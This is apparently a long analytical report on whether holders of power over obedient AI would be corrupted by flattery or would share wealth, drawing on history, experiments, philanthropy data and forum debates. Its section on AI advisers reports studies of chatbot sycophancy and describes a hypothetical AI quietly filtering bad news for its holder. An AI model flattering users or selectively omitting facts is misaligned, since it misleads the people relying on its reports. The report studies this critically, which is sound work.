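The experiments provide little direct evidence about any holder of such power. Their participants were mostly students, several of the groups came from business schools, and they held power for an hour or so over people they would never knowingly meet. MacLellan cites an experiment in which nurses gave more to a shared fund than business and economics students did, so the participants' initial level of selfishness may not be typical of other people. Increasing the number of followers from one to three also doesn't show how authority over a hundred million people would affect someone.

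The evidence about missing penalties does carry over, since a holder of obedient AI would have even less to fear than an anonymous student. Many ordinary people will break a rule they have just endorsed, for small gains, if nobody can find out or do anything about it. A holder would already be rich, so money would tempt them less than it tempts a student, but the chance to silence a critic or get rid of a rival might tempt them more.

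Mayors and dictators held power long enough to change, but they all had to deal with rivals, supporters and the fear of losing office. Some of their worst behaviour, such as paying off cronies, was a way to stay in power, and someone whose power is secure would not need it. Long rule may therefore harm a secure holder less than it harms a dictator. It could also harm them more, because the need to keep supporters happy sometimes restrained dictators.

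Jefferson's account only partly fits a holder. The masters he described were brutal partly because they had to force unwilling people to work every day, and obedient machines don't need forcing. A holder who rarely dealt with anyone might have fewer occasions for rage than a Virginia planter did. But Jefferson's remark about idleness and Mill's point about unearned privileges would both apply to anyone whose machines did everything. The founder of an AI company will at least have spent years persuading investors and engineers who could say no. The founder's children might grow up with obedient AI and inherit control over it without ever having had to persuade anyone. Experiments can't reproduce that childhood, and the closest descriptions of it are still Jefferson's and Mill's accounts of the sons of masters, lords and kings.

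## How flattery and isolation distort a holder's judgement

Power can worsen a holder's judgement without changing their character. People mislead those who can reward or punish them, and the holder may never notice, because a false belief feels just like a true one. Someone who sincerely wants a town to be healthy may still ruin it if everyone around them gains by saying that it is doing well. This report counts that as corruption because power is the cause.

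### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe argues that a ruler can't use force to find out what his subjects think. People who expect punishment for criticism will praise him whether or not they admire him, so he can't learn from their praise whether they do. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it and dinner guests begged him to sing, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

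The dictator's dilemma is that the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him. Repression meant to protect him may leave him unaware of how much people hate him. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) model this formally in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* In their model, when a regime is repressive enough, the ruler can't tell how popular he is, so he has to either send police against a threat that may not exist or hold back and hope that it doesn't. But his opponents can't tell either, and they may each think they are nearly alone, which helps him.

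The same problem affects any question a ruler asks. If a plan is as likely to be failing as working, he might ask ten advisers, all of whom know which. If the plan is working, they say so. If it is failing, each one admits it with some probability that depends on how frightened he is. If each would admit failure half the time, hearing from all ten that the plan is working makes it almost certain that it is. If each would admit failure only one time in twenty, the same ten answers raise the chance that the plan is working only from 50% to about 63%. The ruler hears the same answers in both cases, so if he overestimates his advisers' courage, he will be too confident that the plan is working.

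Rulers often make this worse by getting rid of people who do speak up. Zelenin (2012), in *N.S. Khrushchev's Agrarian Policy and Agriculture in the USSR*, gives several examples from the career of Nikita Khrushchev, who became head of the Soviet Communist Party in 1953. When the leaders of Kazakhstan objected that ploughing up the steppe would take pasture from Kazakh herders, he had them replaced with two outsiders. He ignored dry-farming specialists who advised resting the new land regularly. Latvia's agriculture minister lost his post shortly after Khrushchev told him, "You do not love corn," and dismissals like these showed other officials which opinions were safe.

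### The Ryazan meat campaign

Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States in meat production, which meant tripling output. He turned to Ryazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow, because its party chief, Aleksei Larionov, had reported that milk yields there had tripled in five years. In *Scandal in Riazan*, Gorlizki (2013) uses party archives to reconstruct what followed, and finds that the milk figures were false.

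On 30 December 1958 the regional party conference pledged 75,000 tons of meat for the coming year, about one and a half times the official quota, and Larionov telephoned Khrushchev with the news. Three days later one of Khrushchev's most trusted agents arrived and asked, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf, for 150,000 tons. Larionov agreed, *Pravda* printed the pledge on its front page, and in February Khrushchev visited Ryazan and said how pleased he was. So the impossible number seems to have come from Moscow.

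By October the region did not have enough cattle to keep the pledge. Larionov called in the district party secretaries, got promises from two loyal ones first, and then asked the rest by name. One recalled that nobody had to explain how he would do it. A special commission then demanded animals from farms and households, sometimes telephoning at four in the morning. When a finance official raised the question of deception, Larionov threatened to throw him out of the window.

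In December 1959 Ryazan announced that it had delivered the full 150,000 tons. Investigators later worked out roughly where the figure had come from.

| What Ryazan counted as meat in 1959 | Tons |
|---|---|
| Meat the region had really produced | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought on the market, often outside the region | 39,500 |
| Cattle weighed but left on the farms to fatten, some of them counted twice or invented | 31,200 |
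| Meat that existed only on receipts | at least 16,800 |

In the last and boldest method, village shops sold meat meant for local people back to the farms, which handed it in again as new. Since only the paperwork had to move, the same meat could be handed in any number of times.

Warnings did reach Moscow. In the spring of 1959 inspectors found fraud on eleven state farms, but Larionov's lobbying stopped the investigation. In October a statistics official, suspicious that 26,300 tons had appeared in ten days, sent two men to check, but Larionov had them recalled. The following April a local procurement worker, Aleksei Evtiukhin, wrote to Khrushchev to ask where the meat was. His district secretary gathered more than sixty signatures calling him a slanderer, and Evtiukhin backed down. Moscow also received a convincing warning about another district, but roughly sixty local officials signed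 a letter denying it. Averkii Aristov, the senior official who should have acted, asked afterwards how the leadership could have disbelieved so many comrades.

The campaign left the region's collective farms almost 350 million roubles in debt, and they had slaughtered young and dairy cattle that they needed for later years. Larionov, by now drinking heavily, had pledged 200,000 tons for 1960. He killed himself that September, on the eve of his dismissal. Khrushchev then approved investigations in other regions, which led to the largest purge of regional party chiefs since Stalin's death. When his colleagues removed him in 1964, they brought up Ryazan. Even after the investigation, the leadership officially maintained that Ryazan had honestly met two-thirds of its target, although at least one leader had said in a meeting that this was untrue.

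Ryazan was an extreme case, but shortages were widespread. Within a few years Khrushchev told Soviet leaders that the country had produced less food the previous year than in 1958. Time's *The Breadline Society* quotes his explanation, "we just don't have enough".

Fear doesn't fully explain the fraud. Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, a similar region whose party chief, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was even harsher. In 1954 and 1955 Pcheliakov replaced 40 district party chiefs in a region with 42 districts. Yet Kirov produced under 1,000 tons of receipts for imaginary meat in 1959. Such a fraud needs many people who trust one another to keep quiet, and Larionov had spent ten years promoting and protecting such people. Pcheliakov's subordinates loathed him, and in 1960 Moscow received 5,281 complaints from the region, many of them about how he ran it. So although fear can stop people from telling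 a ruler the truth to his face, it can also keep them from trusting one another enough to organise a lie. A comparison of two regions can't show how general this pattern is.

### False harvests in China

During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to transform China's economy, officials told the same kind of lie on a far larger scale. In 1958 local officials competed to announce record harvests, and the government claimed 375 million tons of grain when the true figure was about 200 million. Mao wondered aloud what the country would do with so much food. The state based its grain purchases on these claims, and in 1959, when the harvest fell to about 170 million tons, it took roughly 40%, though it sold some back to the villages. Most estimates of famine deaths lie between 15 and 45 million. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared argue that even the 1959 harvest could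 have prevented mass starvation if the state had distributed it by need.

False harvest reports partly deceived Mao, but he was also partly to blame for them. In April 1959 he wrote to local officials urging them to report only what they had really harvested, and he may well have meant it. In July his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a private letter criticising the exaggeration. Mao circulated the letter to other leaders, dismissed Peng and began a campaign against officials who shared Peng's views. Reporting hunger then became very dangerous.

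### Whether an AI adviser would tell the truth

AI could solve part of this problem. It could count cattle from satellite and camera images without asking a district secretary, and it has no career to protect. It would be worse at finding out what people think, because people who know that an AI reads their messages will write only what they feel safe writing.

A holder with obedient soldiers and police would also need this knowledge less. If no rebellion could succeed, it would no longer be dangerous for him not to know how many people wanted one, so the dictator's dilemma would largely disappear. He would also lose one of the few selfish reasons a ruler has to find out how his subjects are doing. Believing Larionov hurt Khrushchev himself, whereas a secure holder's mistakes about other people would mostly hurt those people.

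Some who think that secure power improves its holder expect AI to be the honest adviser that rulers have always lacked. They accept that current systems flatter their users, but argue that a superintelligence couldn't do it by accident, because to plan or invent anything it would have to be very good at telling truth from wishful thinking. It would flatter its holder only if he told it to, and he would remember doing so, whereas ordinary self-deception works because people don't notice it.

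Their opponents reply that rulers have always wanted yes-men and will now want a yes-man AI. A ruler who hears only agreement may become isolated and come to see other people as less important or less real. As evidence that rulers will want such an AI, they cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic. But that dispute was about limits on how officials could use an AI, and a government might well want an AI that obeys every order and still reports accurately.

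The argument that a superintelligence wouldn't flatter by accident shows that it would know the truth, but not that it would tell it. A lawyer can know how weak her client's case is and still write a glowing account of it. Whether an AI reports what it knows depends on what its developers trained it to do and what its user asks for, and experiments with current chatbots suggest that users ask for flattery without realising it.

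### What flattering chatbots do to people

Researchers call this tendency to agree with and flatter users sycophancy. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared advice from 11 leading AI models with advice from people and found that the models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often. When given posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side about half the time.

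In one experiment, about 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had set up either to take their side or to be more critical. After a single conversation, people who had used the flattering version were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

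In three experiments reported by Steve Rathje and colleagues in 2025, 3,285 people talked to chatbots about political topics. Chatbots that agreed with people made them more extreme and more certain in their views, and chatbots that disagreed did the opposite. People considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. The one-sided choice of facts changed people's opinions, while the praise mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

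A holder could end up with a flatterer without knowingly asking for one, because someone who sees disagreement as bias may sincerely ask for a fairer adviser. Forbidding the adviser to lie wouldn't help if it flattered him through its choice of which true facts to mention. The experiments are limited, since they measured the effects of brief conversations on ordinary people, mostly through what those people said they believed or intended to do.

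Developers can reduce sycophancy when they try. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it praised users' bad ideas. The company partly blamed training that gave weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. In its own tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, released that August. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its newest models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than an earlier model, Opus 4.1. Each company used its own tests, so their figures can't be compared.

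Anthropic also tested whether its models would recover from earlier flattery by having them take over real conversations in which a previous model had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course about 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. A holder might talk with an AI adviser for decades, so habits formed early could matter a great deal.

These results suggest that sycophancy is a fault that engineers can fix, as the optimists say, but customers don't always want them to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many users complained about losing the older, warmer model that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

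### A holder who dislikes the answer

Suppose a holder moves 30,000 people out of a river valley to build a reservoir, and gives them better houses elsewhere. Critics say the move is killing old people. He asks his AI whether they have a point, and he dislikes its answer. It tells him that they do, because about 300 of the older residents would have died in a normal year and 400 died in the first year after the move, many of them after losing neighbours who used to look in on them.

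The holder is already better off than Khrushchev was, because the figure he has is accurate and nobody had to risk a career to give it to him. The AI can suggest housing old neighbours near each other, which would cost him almost nothing. Many people act on bad news when the remedy is cheap, and he may do so that afternoon.

He probably wouldn't order the AI to say that the critics are wrong, since he would know that the answer was worthless. He is more likely to ask for something reasonable. He wants the deaths put in context, so the next report opens with the new houses. He points out that some of the critics opposed the reservoir from the start, so the AI gives their complaints less space. He has a lot to read, so he asks for a report each month instead of each week. If he made five requests like these and each removed a fifth of the remaining bad news, only about a third of it would reach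 him, and he would remember asking for balance and brevity.

Obedience doesn't settle what an AI should do when its holder wants to know whether his project is hurting people but also wants to stop feeling accused. An AI trained to please him would serve the second wish. A better one might point out that his last five requests had removed most of the deaths from his reports. He could then thank it or tell it to stop giving such warnings. He could order it early on to keep warning him whatever he said later, but an obedient AI would let him cancel that order too.

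He would probably never make such requests about the dam, because it might burst if his AI softened its reports on the concrete. Bad news about the people he moved only makes him uncomfortable. So an AI adviser would probably make a holder far better informed than any past ruler about whatever could wreck his plans, but do much less to correct his beliefs about himself and about people who can't affect him.

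## Would the holders share when sharing costs them little?

A holder might know how badly other people were doing and still not help them. Helping has usually been expensive, as Lord Dunmore found when he fed his tenants on Harris through a famine, but obedient AI might make it almost free. Some people who worry about concentrated power find this reassuring. They reason that if AI multiplied the world's output many times, a tiny part of it would make everyone comfortable, and most people have at least a little goodwill towards strangers. The holder could tell his AI to look after people and wouldn't have to organise anything himself.

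The argument that the holders would share requires only slight goodwill from them, provided they have no stronger reason to refuse and sharing really does cost them little.

### What 1% would buy

The world produces about $110 trillion a year, or roughly $13,400 for each of its 8.2 billion people. Suppose output grew by 30% a year and the holders gave away 1% of it in equal shares.

| Years of 30% growth | World output | 1% of output, per person | Share of output needed to give everyone $13,400 |
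|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $110 trillion | $134 | 100% |
| 5 | $408 trillion | $498 | 27% |
| 10 | about $1,500 trillion | $1,850 | 7% |
| 15 | about $5,600 trillion | $6,900 | 2% |
| 20 | about $20,900 trillion | $25,500 | 0.5% |

After ten years, sharing 1% would lift everyone above the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, though a laid-off accountant in Madrid couldn't live on their share. After twenty years, a family of four would get about $102,000 a year, and the holders would keep the other 99%.

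The $25,500 figure depends mostly on the assumed growth rate of 30% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. At 3%, closer to its recent rate, 1% of output would come to about $240 per person after twenty years, and at 10% to about $900. Population matters much less. If there were 9.4 billion people by then, the $25,500 would fall to about $22,000.

A more serious problem is that sharing would be expensive when people first needed it. If AI took most people's jobs within five years, giving everyone today's average income would cost the holders more than a quarter of output.

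It is also unclear what the money would buy. AI could make clothes, medicines and legal advice very cheap, but it can't make more land. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5% of total income, which allows a rough calculation. If that share stayed the same while output grew 190-fold, rent on land, minerals and energy sources would grow 190-fold too. People living on 1% of output could then afford at most a fifth of the world's natural resources, even if they spent nothing on anything else. Today they use nearly all of them. Someone who owned a house outright might be wealthy, but a tenant would be bidding for space against data centres and solar farms.

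This needn't happen. Holders could get their energy from deserts or from orbit, and better technology might let people live well on much less land. But a holder who wanted everyone to be comfortable might have to leave them land and energy as well as money, and he would have other uses for the land and energy.

### Whether rich people care less about others

Most people show some goodwill, at least in a laboratory. In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person some money and lets them choose how much to share with someone who has no say. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* cites a review of 131 papers in which people gave away about 28% of the money on average and about 64% of them gave something.

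The economist John List showed in 2007 that such generosity depends heavily on the choices available. About seven in ten of his participants gave something when they could only keep the money or give some away. When they could also take up to $5 from the other person, only about one in ten gave anything. Holders who commanded the police would be in the second situation, because they could always take.

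How worrying these figures are depends on the number of holders. If a hundred people had equal shares of the world's output, ten of them could fund the 1% by giving away a tenth of their shares. With a single holder, the funding would depend on one person's character, and about 36% of the people in those experiments gave nothing. The contest for control may also favour people who are less generous than average.

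Some psychologists have given another reason to expect little from the rich. As *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* describes it, people with little money know they have to rely on others, so they pay more attention to other people and treat them more kindly. If this is right, the holders of obedient AI, who would rely on nobody, should be among the least compassionate people alive.

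The best-known evidence for this view is the seven studies in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012). In two of them, upper-class drivers, identified by their cars, were more likely to break the law at junctions and crossings. In the laboratory, upper-class people were more likely to take valued goods from others, lie in a negotiation and cheat to win a prize. Piff and his colleagues thought this was partly because upper-class people viewed greed more favourably.

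Most attempts to repeat these results have failed. In *Social status and unethical behavior*, Jung, Smeets and colleagues repeated the two driving studies and found no sign that people of higher status behaved worse. In *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) repeated the negotiation study as part of a survey of 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. Upper-class people weren't more willing to lie in any country, and in three they were slightly less willing.

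Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017), in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, repeated the study of greed four times with more than 900 people. They found no evidence that richer people were more willing to behave unethically. But in three of the four attempts, people became more willing to do so after listing some benefits of greed, whatever their income. Many people would probably be willing to describe those benefits to a holder.

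Batruch and colleagues confirmed that people of higher class were more narcissistic and felt more entitled in every country studied except Switzerland. So the rich may think more highly of themselves without treating others any worse.

### Letters to the wrong address

People may try to look good in questionnaires and games. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided this by deliberately misdelivering 360 letters in a Dutch city. Half went to rich households, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and half to poor ones, with about €27,000. Anyone could see through the envelope that it held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson. It also held either a banknote or a card of the same value that only the grandson could cash.

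The rich households sent on 81% of the letters and the poor ones 38%. The poor households' greater need for money can't fully explain the gap, because the rich also sent on more of the cards, which were worthless to anyone but the addressee (86% against 48%). Poor households sent on fewer letters as the weeks passed after payday, so worry about money probably explains some of the remaining gap. *Are the Rich More Selfish Than the Poor*, a 2017 working paper on the same experiment, concluded that the two groups cared about others equally after adjusting for such pressures. In the published version, a gap remained after similar adjustments.

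Either way, wealth didn't make these people less helpful. For the 1% argument, however, the letters that rich households kept matter as much as the ones they returned. People the researchers surveyed thought reposting a letter would take about three minutes, and a millionaire has little use for a stranger's banknote, yet rich households didn't return about one letter in five. Most of them probably meant no harm and either couldn't be bothered or forgot, and an AI could at least help with the forgetting.

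A 2015 study of Dutch millionaires by Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy is even more encouraging. Bank clients with at least €1 million in their accounts decided how to divide €100 with someone on a low income. They gave away about €70 on average, more than people had given in earlier experiments of this kind. They gave less when the other person could reject the offer and leave both with nothing, which is evidence against the idea that rich people are decent only to those who can hurt them. But €100 was trivial to them, they knew that researchers would see their answers, and they had volunteered.

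Ellwood (2022), in *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money*, reports a similar pattern, and also that people of higher status were less generous with their time. This counts in favour of the 1% argument, since an AI would supply the time.

### What lottery winners do

None of this shows what wealth does to a person, because people who get rich may have been different to begin with. Lotteries help with this problem because luck decides who wins.

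*Transitory Income Windfalls and Charitable Giving* (Geys and Sørensen, 2025) uses official Norwegian records from 1993 to 2021. Small prizes made no meaningful difference to giving. People who won more than $10,000 became more likely to give to charity, and those who gave donated a larger share of their income, for years afterwards. *Wealth and charitable giving* (Kotsadam and Somville, 2024) studies an Ethiopian housing lottery that made its winners much richer. When the researchers offered them the chance to give, winners were no more likely than losers to do so. Winners gave slightly more money, but not a larger share of their income.

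Even the less flattering Ethiopian result would be enough for the 1% argument, because someone who keeps giving 1% of their income as it grows a thousandfold will give a thousand times as much.

Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players for *The Causal Effects of Wealth on Political Participation and Political Preferences* and found no evidence that winning changed their moral values. But the more the players had won, the more they disliked taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. This dislike seemed to fade with time, perhaps because they had spent the money.

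Together, these studies suggest that wealth leaves people about as generous as before, or slightly more so, but more opposed to being made to share. A lottery winner who dislikes the inheritance tax can only vote against it, whereas a holder might be able to abolish it and wouldn't run out of money.

### What billionaires have given

A holder who gave away 1% of his income every year and saved nearly all the rest would end up having given away about 1% of his fortune. By that standard, American billionaires look more generous than their reputation suggests. Forbes scores the 400 richest Americans on the share of their fortunes they have given away, counting only money that has reached charities. It has repeatedly found that most have given less than 5% and only a few more than 20%. About a third have given less than 1%.

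Many of the rich promise far more. Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started the Giving Pledge in 2010, and more than 250 people and couples have since promised to give away at least half their wealth during their lifetimes or in their wills. The pledge is not legally binding. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing research group, looked at the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in the first year. Thirty-two were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by about 166% after inflation. The group also judged that only eight of the 22 signatories who had died had fulfilled the pledge.

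This is partly because large fortunes grow quickly. Someone who gives away 5% a year of a fortune that earns 10% still gets richer. MacKenzie Scott, who received her Amazon shares in her divorce from Jeff Bezos, has given away more than $26 billion since 2019 and is still one of the richest women in the world. If fortunes grew by 30% a year, hardly anyone could give money away fast enough to become poorer.

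Who receives the money is a bigger worry than how much people give. Americans gave about $590 billion to charity in 2024, which is about 2% of GDP and twice the share the 1% argument requires. But only about 6% of that went to international causes. The economist Paul Niehaus and colleagues estimated in 2025 that direct payments could nearly end extreme poverty for about 0.3% of world output a year. People in rich countries could have paid that for decades without much hardship, but they haven't.

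Extreme poverty persists partly because nobody can end it alone, and each donor knows that their own gift will barely reduce it. A holder could end it with one decision, so he would get all the credit if he did and could not blame others if he didn't. This is probably the best reason to hope that holders would do better than today's rich.

### What AI founders have promised

Some of the people who run leading AI companies have promised to give away more than most billionaires have. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that all its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, but he has said he owns no shares in OpenAI, so the pledge wouldn't cover its profits. OpenAI's non-profit foundation said it would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting people from the risks of AI. Mark Zuckerberg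 and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised in 2015 to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. They give through a company they control, which can also make investments.

Elon Musk, whose companies make the Grok AI models, signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. In 2023 his foundation gave away about $421 million less than the legal minimum, though the law allowed it to make up the difference later. The investor Peter Thiel has said he urged Musk to withdraw his pledge.

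These promises are some evidence that the founders care about sharing, since a founder who didn't could have said nothing. But the founders made them while they still needed employees, customers and governments, who all prefer generous founders to greedy ones. A founder could also give away a great deal of money and still decide what the AI did.

### Ten thousand owners who trade with each other

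Adam Smith wrote that we expect our dinner from the butcher's regard for his own interest, not from his benevolence. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a LessWrong essay, argues that AI would leave most people dependent on benevolence alone. It imagines 10,000 people who own all the AI and robots, trade the goods their machines make with one another, and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Neither strikes nor revolts can change their minds.

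If those 10,000 people shared the output in the table equally, each would have about $150 billion a year after ten years, and giving away 1% would cost each of them $1.5 billion. They would hardly miss it. But each would know that everyone would be almost as well off if he alone didn't pay, so he would have the same excuse for not giving that donors have today.

The phrase "fend for themselves" could describe people who keep their land and other resources or people who lose them. If the owners took nothing from anyone, the other 8.2 billion people would still have their farms, factories and skills, and they could go on trading with one another much as they do now. In reply to the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the owners would presumably have to own or steal all the natural resources too, because otherwise the rest of the world would just build AI later. He therefore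 thought of the scenario as a violent takeover, not a peaceful secession. But owners might also get the land without violence by outbidding everyone else for it, as sheep farmers did in the Highlands.

Christiano's main objection was that taxes don't depend on benevolence, because governments collect them by threatening force and voters keep formal power over governments even when nobody needs their work. He added that capitalists likewise already rely on other people to uphold their property rights. He doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers earn 60% of national income. The essay's author replied that the old institutions might last for a while out of inertia, but that people in power would gradually discover what they could now get away with.

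The disagreement is mostly about who would command the machines. If a government that answers to voters commands them, the owners' generosity hardly matters, because voters can take whatever share they choose, whether 1% or 30%. If the owners command them, or if the government no longer answers to voters, everyone else depends on the generosity of whoever is in command.

The essay suggests giving each citizen a literal share of control, perhaps a piece of a cryptographic key that the AI would require before accepting an order. It leaves open how to design this so that no single person could freeze the country but thousands or millions acting together would have real power. The scheme would probably work only within one country. The fund that Altman proposed in 2021, which would tax large companies and land and pay the proceeds to every adult American, has the same problem. Americans might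 do well out of it while people elsewhere lost their jobs to American companies and got nothing.

### Rivals who can't spare anything

Holders with rivals might feel unable to spare even 1%. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, a blogger's essay, describes a government that at first taxes the machines and pays everyone welfare. In the essay's scenario, war then comes and the government seizes the companies, since AI systems would be just as productive under a new owner. Founders who had promised to give away their shares no longer have any. Officials then lose control to the machines too, so no human can share the wealth.

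A rough calculation suggests that a holder who gave away 1% of its output wouldn't lose a war because of it. Suppose two rivals each reinvest everything they produce and grow by 30% a year. If one gives away 1% of its output and its growth slows in proportion, to 29.7%, its economy will be about 4.5% smaller than the other's after twenty years. If it gives away 10%, it will grow by 27% a year and end up 37% smaller.

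Competition is therefore a poor excuse for refusing people 1% but quite a good one for refusing them 10%. Unfortunately, 1% wouldn't be enough to live on in most countries for the first ten or fifteen years, which is probably when rivals would be competing hardest. A holder who had beaten his rivals, or made a lasting peace with them, would no longer have this excuse.

### Rank and conditions

Some holders might care less about having a lot than about having more than anyone else. In a survey at Harvard that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published in 1998, about half the respondents said they would rather earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000 than $100,000 where others earned $200,000.

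A holder who felt this way could still afford to give away 1% of his wealth, because he would keep the other 99% and his rank. He might even enjoy it, since a gift to the whole world would show off his status. But he would have a reason to refuse other people anything that let them catch up with him, such as ownership of the machines or a say in what the machines do, even if he gave them large allowances.

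He might also attach conditions. In 1914 Henry Ford began paying many of his workers $5 a day, about twice their previous pay, but about half of it was a share of profits that depended on how they lived. His company sent inspectors to their homes to ask about drinking, savings and cleanliness. Ford had trouble keeping the workers he needed, which limited how much he could demand, and he had to pay the inspectors. An AI could check on everyone all the time for almost nothing, and people with no other income couldn't turn the money down.

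Holders can also attach conditions out of sincere conviction. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, gave away about 90% of his fortune and paid for more than 2,500 libraries, usually on condition that the town provide the site and pay the running costs. But he thought that most charity did harm, and that it would be better to throw the money into the sea than to spend it encouraging "the slothful, the drunken, the unworthy". A holder who shared Carnegie's opinions might build libraries everywhere and still refuse on principle to send anyone $25,500 a year.

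### Holders who would rather help someone else

The holders could want to help the world without wanting to help the people who have lost their jobs. Chan and Zuckerberg's philanthropy once put a lot of money into education, and Chan co-founded a free school for children from poor families in East Palo Alto, California, in 2016. Their organisation has since concentrated on using AI in biology. In 2025 the school announced that it would close the following year, and parents said they had heard that the couple's money was ending. The organisation promised $50 million to help local families and communities. If its research cures diseases, it may do far more good than the school would have, though not for those children.

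A holder with unusual moral views could go much further and want to spend everything on preserving wild animals, settling other planets, or creating enormous numbers of digital minds that he believed could be happy. If he cared equally about every being that might ever live, he could see 8.2 billion living people as a tiny fraction of those who matter. He wouldn't be selfish or cruel, and arguing that 1% is a small share might not persuade him, because he would see it as taken from a better cause.

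A holder who wanted to help people might still keep putting it off. At 30% a year, a dollar he invests today becomes $190 in twenty years, so he could tell himself that waiting would let him help far more people. He could tell himself the same thing every year, while people who couldn't afford insulin died. If he gave away 1% of each year's gains instead, he would have only about 4.5% less to give at the end of the twenty years.

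## Would secure and absolute power make its holder better or worse?

A holder who shares very little in his first year of control might share far more after fifty years, or nothing at all. Most people who worry about concentrated power expect holders to get worse with time. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher trained in cognitive neuroscience, argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) that "secure power probably purifies", so holders would probably get better. He thinks rulers went bad in the past because they had to fight to win and keep power.

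His argument has five premises:

1. Most people wish others more good than ill.
2. Past rulers were cruel mostly because they needed something, feared someone or didn't know what was going on.
3. Secure control of an obedient superintelligence would remove the need, the fear and the ignorance.
4. People's character follows their circumstances, so a holder in such good circumstances would gradually become a better person.
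5. Holders wouldn't freeze the values they started with, so they would have time to improve.

Herd puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90–99% if one powerful person gained control and kept it for as long as they wanted. He puts the chance that this person would be truly horrible at 1–10%. He says that these figures are unreliable guesses, that he has spent limited time on the question and that he found almost no other close analysis of it.

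Herd developed the argument in a debate with cousin_it, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong who expects holders of such power to treat everyone else terribly. The two rewrote their statements in reply to each other about ten times in a month and still disagreed.

### Goodwill and indifference

Herd counts people as basically good if they wish others more good than harm, and he thinks even most psychopaths qualify. In an earlier online exchange, he guessed that 99% of people are basically good, along with about 95% of those in charge of advanced AI projects. The other person guessed that more than half of people are already cruel or narcissistic or would be corrupted by ultimate power, and that more than half of the rest would ruin the world despite meaning well. On those guesses, fewer than a quarter of people could safely hold such power, though neither person had any way to measure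 this.

Herd's standard is low because he thinks a little goodwill is enough when the holder gives up almost nothing by helping, as in the argument that holders would share 1%. One reader objected that indifference does plenty of harm, and compared Herd's view to the excuse that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". Most people are sometimes tempted to take something from a weaker person, the reader argued, but decent people don't do it. A ruler who hurts people whenever he gains slightly from it is bad enough, even if he never hurts anyone for fun.

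Herd replied that a holder whose machines could make anything he wanted would have nothing to gain by hurting people. This is a good answer for anything machines can make, but it doesn't cover a particular piece of land, other people's obedience or a critic's silence. A holder who was merely indifferent to other people could still hurt them to get those things.

Someone can also wish most people well and hate the rest. *David Althaus's Shortform* reports a pilot survey in which 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners. It also cites reports that senior Iranian officials ordered the rape of female prisoners to keep them out of heaven. One pilot can't show how common such views are, and people may endorse a hell they would never build. But a holder of absolute power could give eight billion people wonderful lives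 and still torment the few million he thought deserved it.

### Russian serfdom

Herd thinks that incompetence, ignorance and greed caused most of the suffering under dictators. He estimates that famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though he says this depends on how one counts deaths that rulers didn't want but accepted. He also points out that Leopold II's agents committed atrocities in the Congo to get rubber, which the AI-run machines of a power holder could make.

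Herd's longest example is Russian serfdom in its last decades, when about 100,000 nobles owned roughly 23 million peasants. He argues that the nobles were mostly selfish and seldom sadistic, that they would have been impoverished by freeing their serfs, and that some of the worst abuses came from nobles facing ruin. He says everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models.

Historians support part of this. By 1859 the nobles had mortgaged about two-thirds of their serfs to state banks, so many really were short of money. In *Unfree Labor* (1987), which compares serfdom with American slavery, Peter Kolchin also agrees with Herd that Russian nobles defended their system less energetically than American slaveholders did. Extreme sadists such as Darya Saltykova, whom investigators found guilty of killing 38 of her serfs, were probably rare, but nobody can count the lesser cases.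 Officials had ignored about twenty complaints against Saltykova before two of her serfs got a petition to Catherine the Great in 1762. In 1767, before the case was over, the government made it a crime for serfs to complain to the monarch about their owners.

Financial need explains less than Herd suggests. Nobles ran up much of their debt on town houses, clothes and entertaining. From 1803 they could free whole villages by agreement and usually charged the serfs for it, so freeing serfs didn't have to ruin a noble. By 1825 they had freed about 47,000 men in this way, out of some ten million. The richest families owned tens of thousands of serfs and could have freed a few villages with little effect on their wealth.

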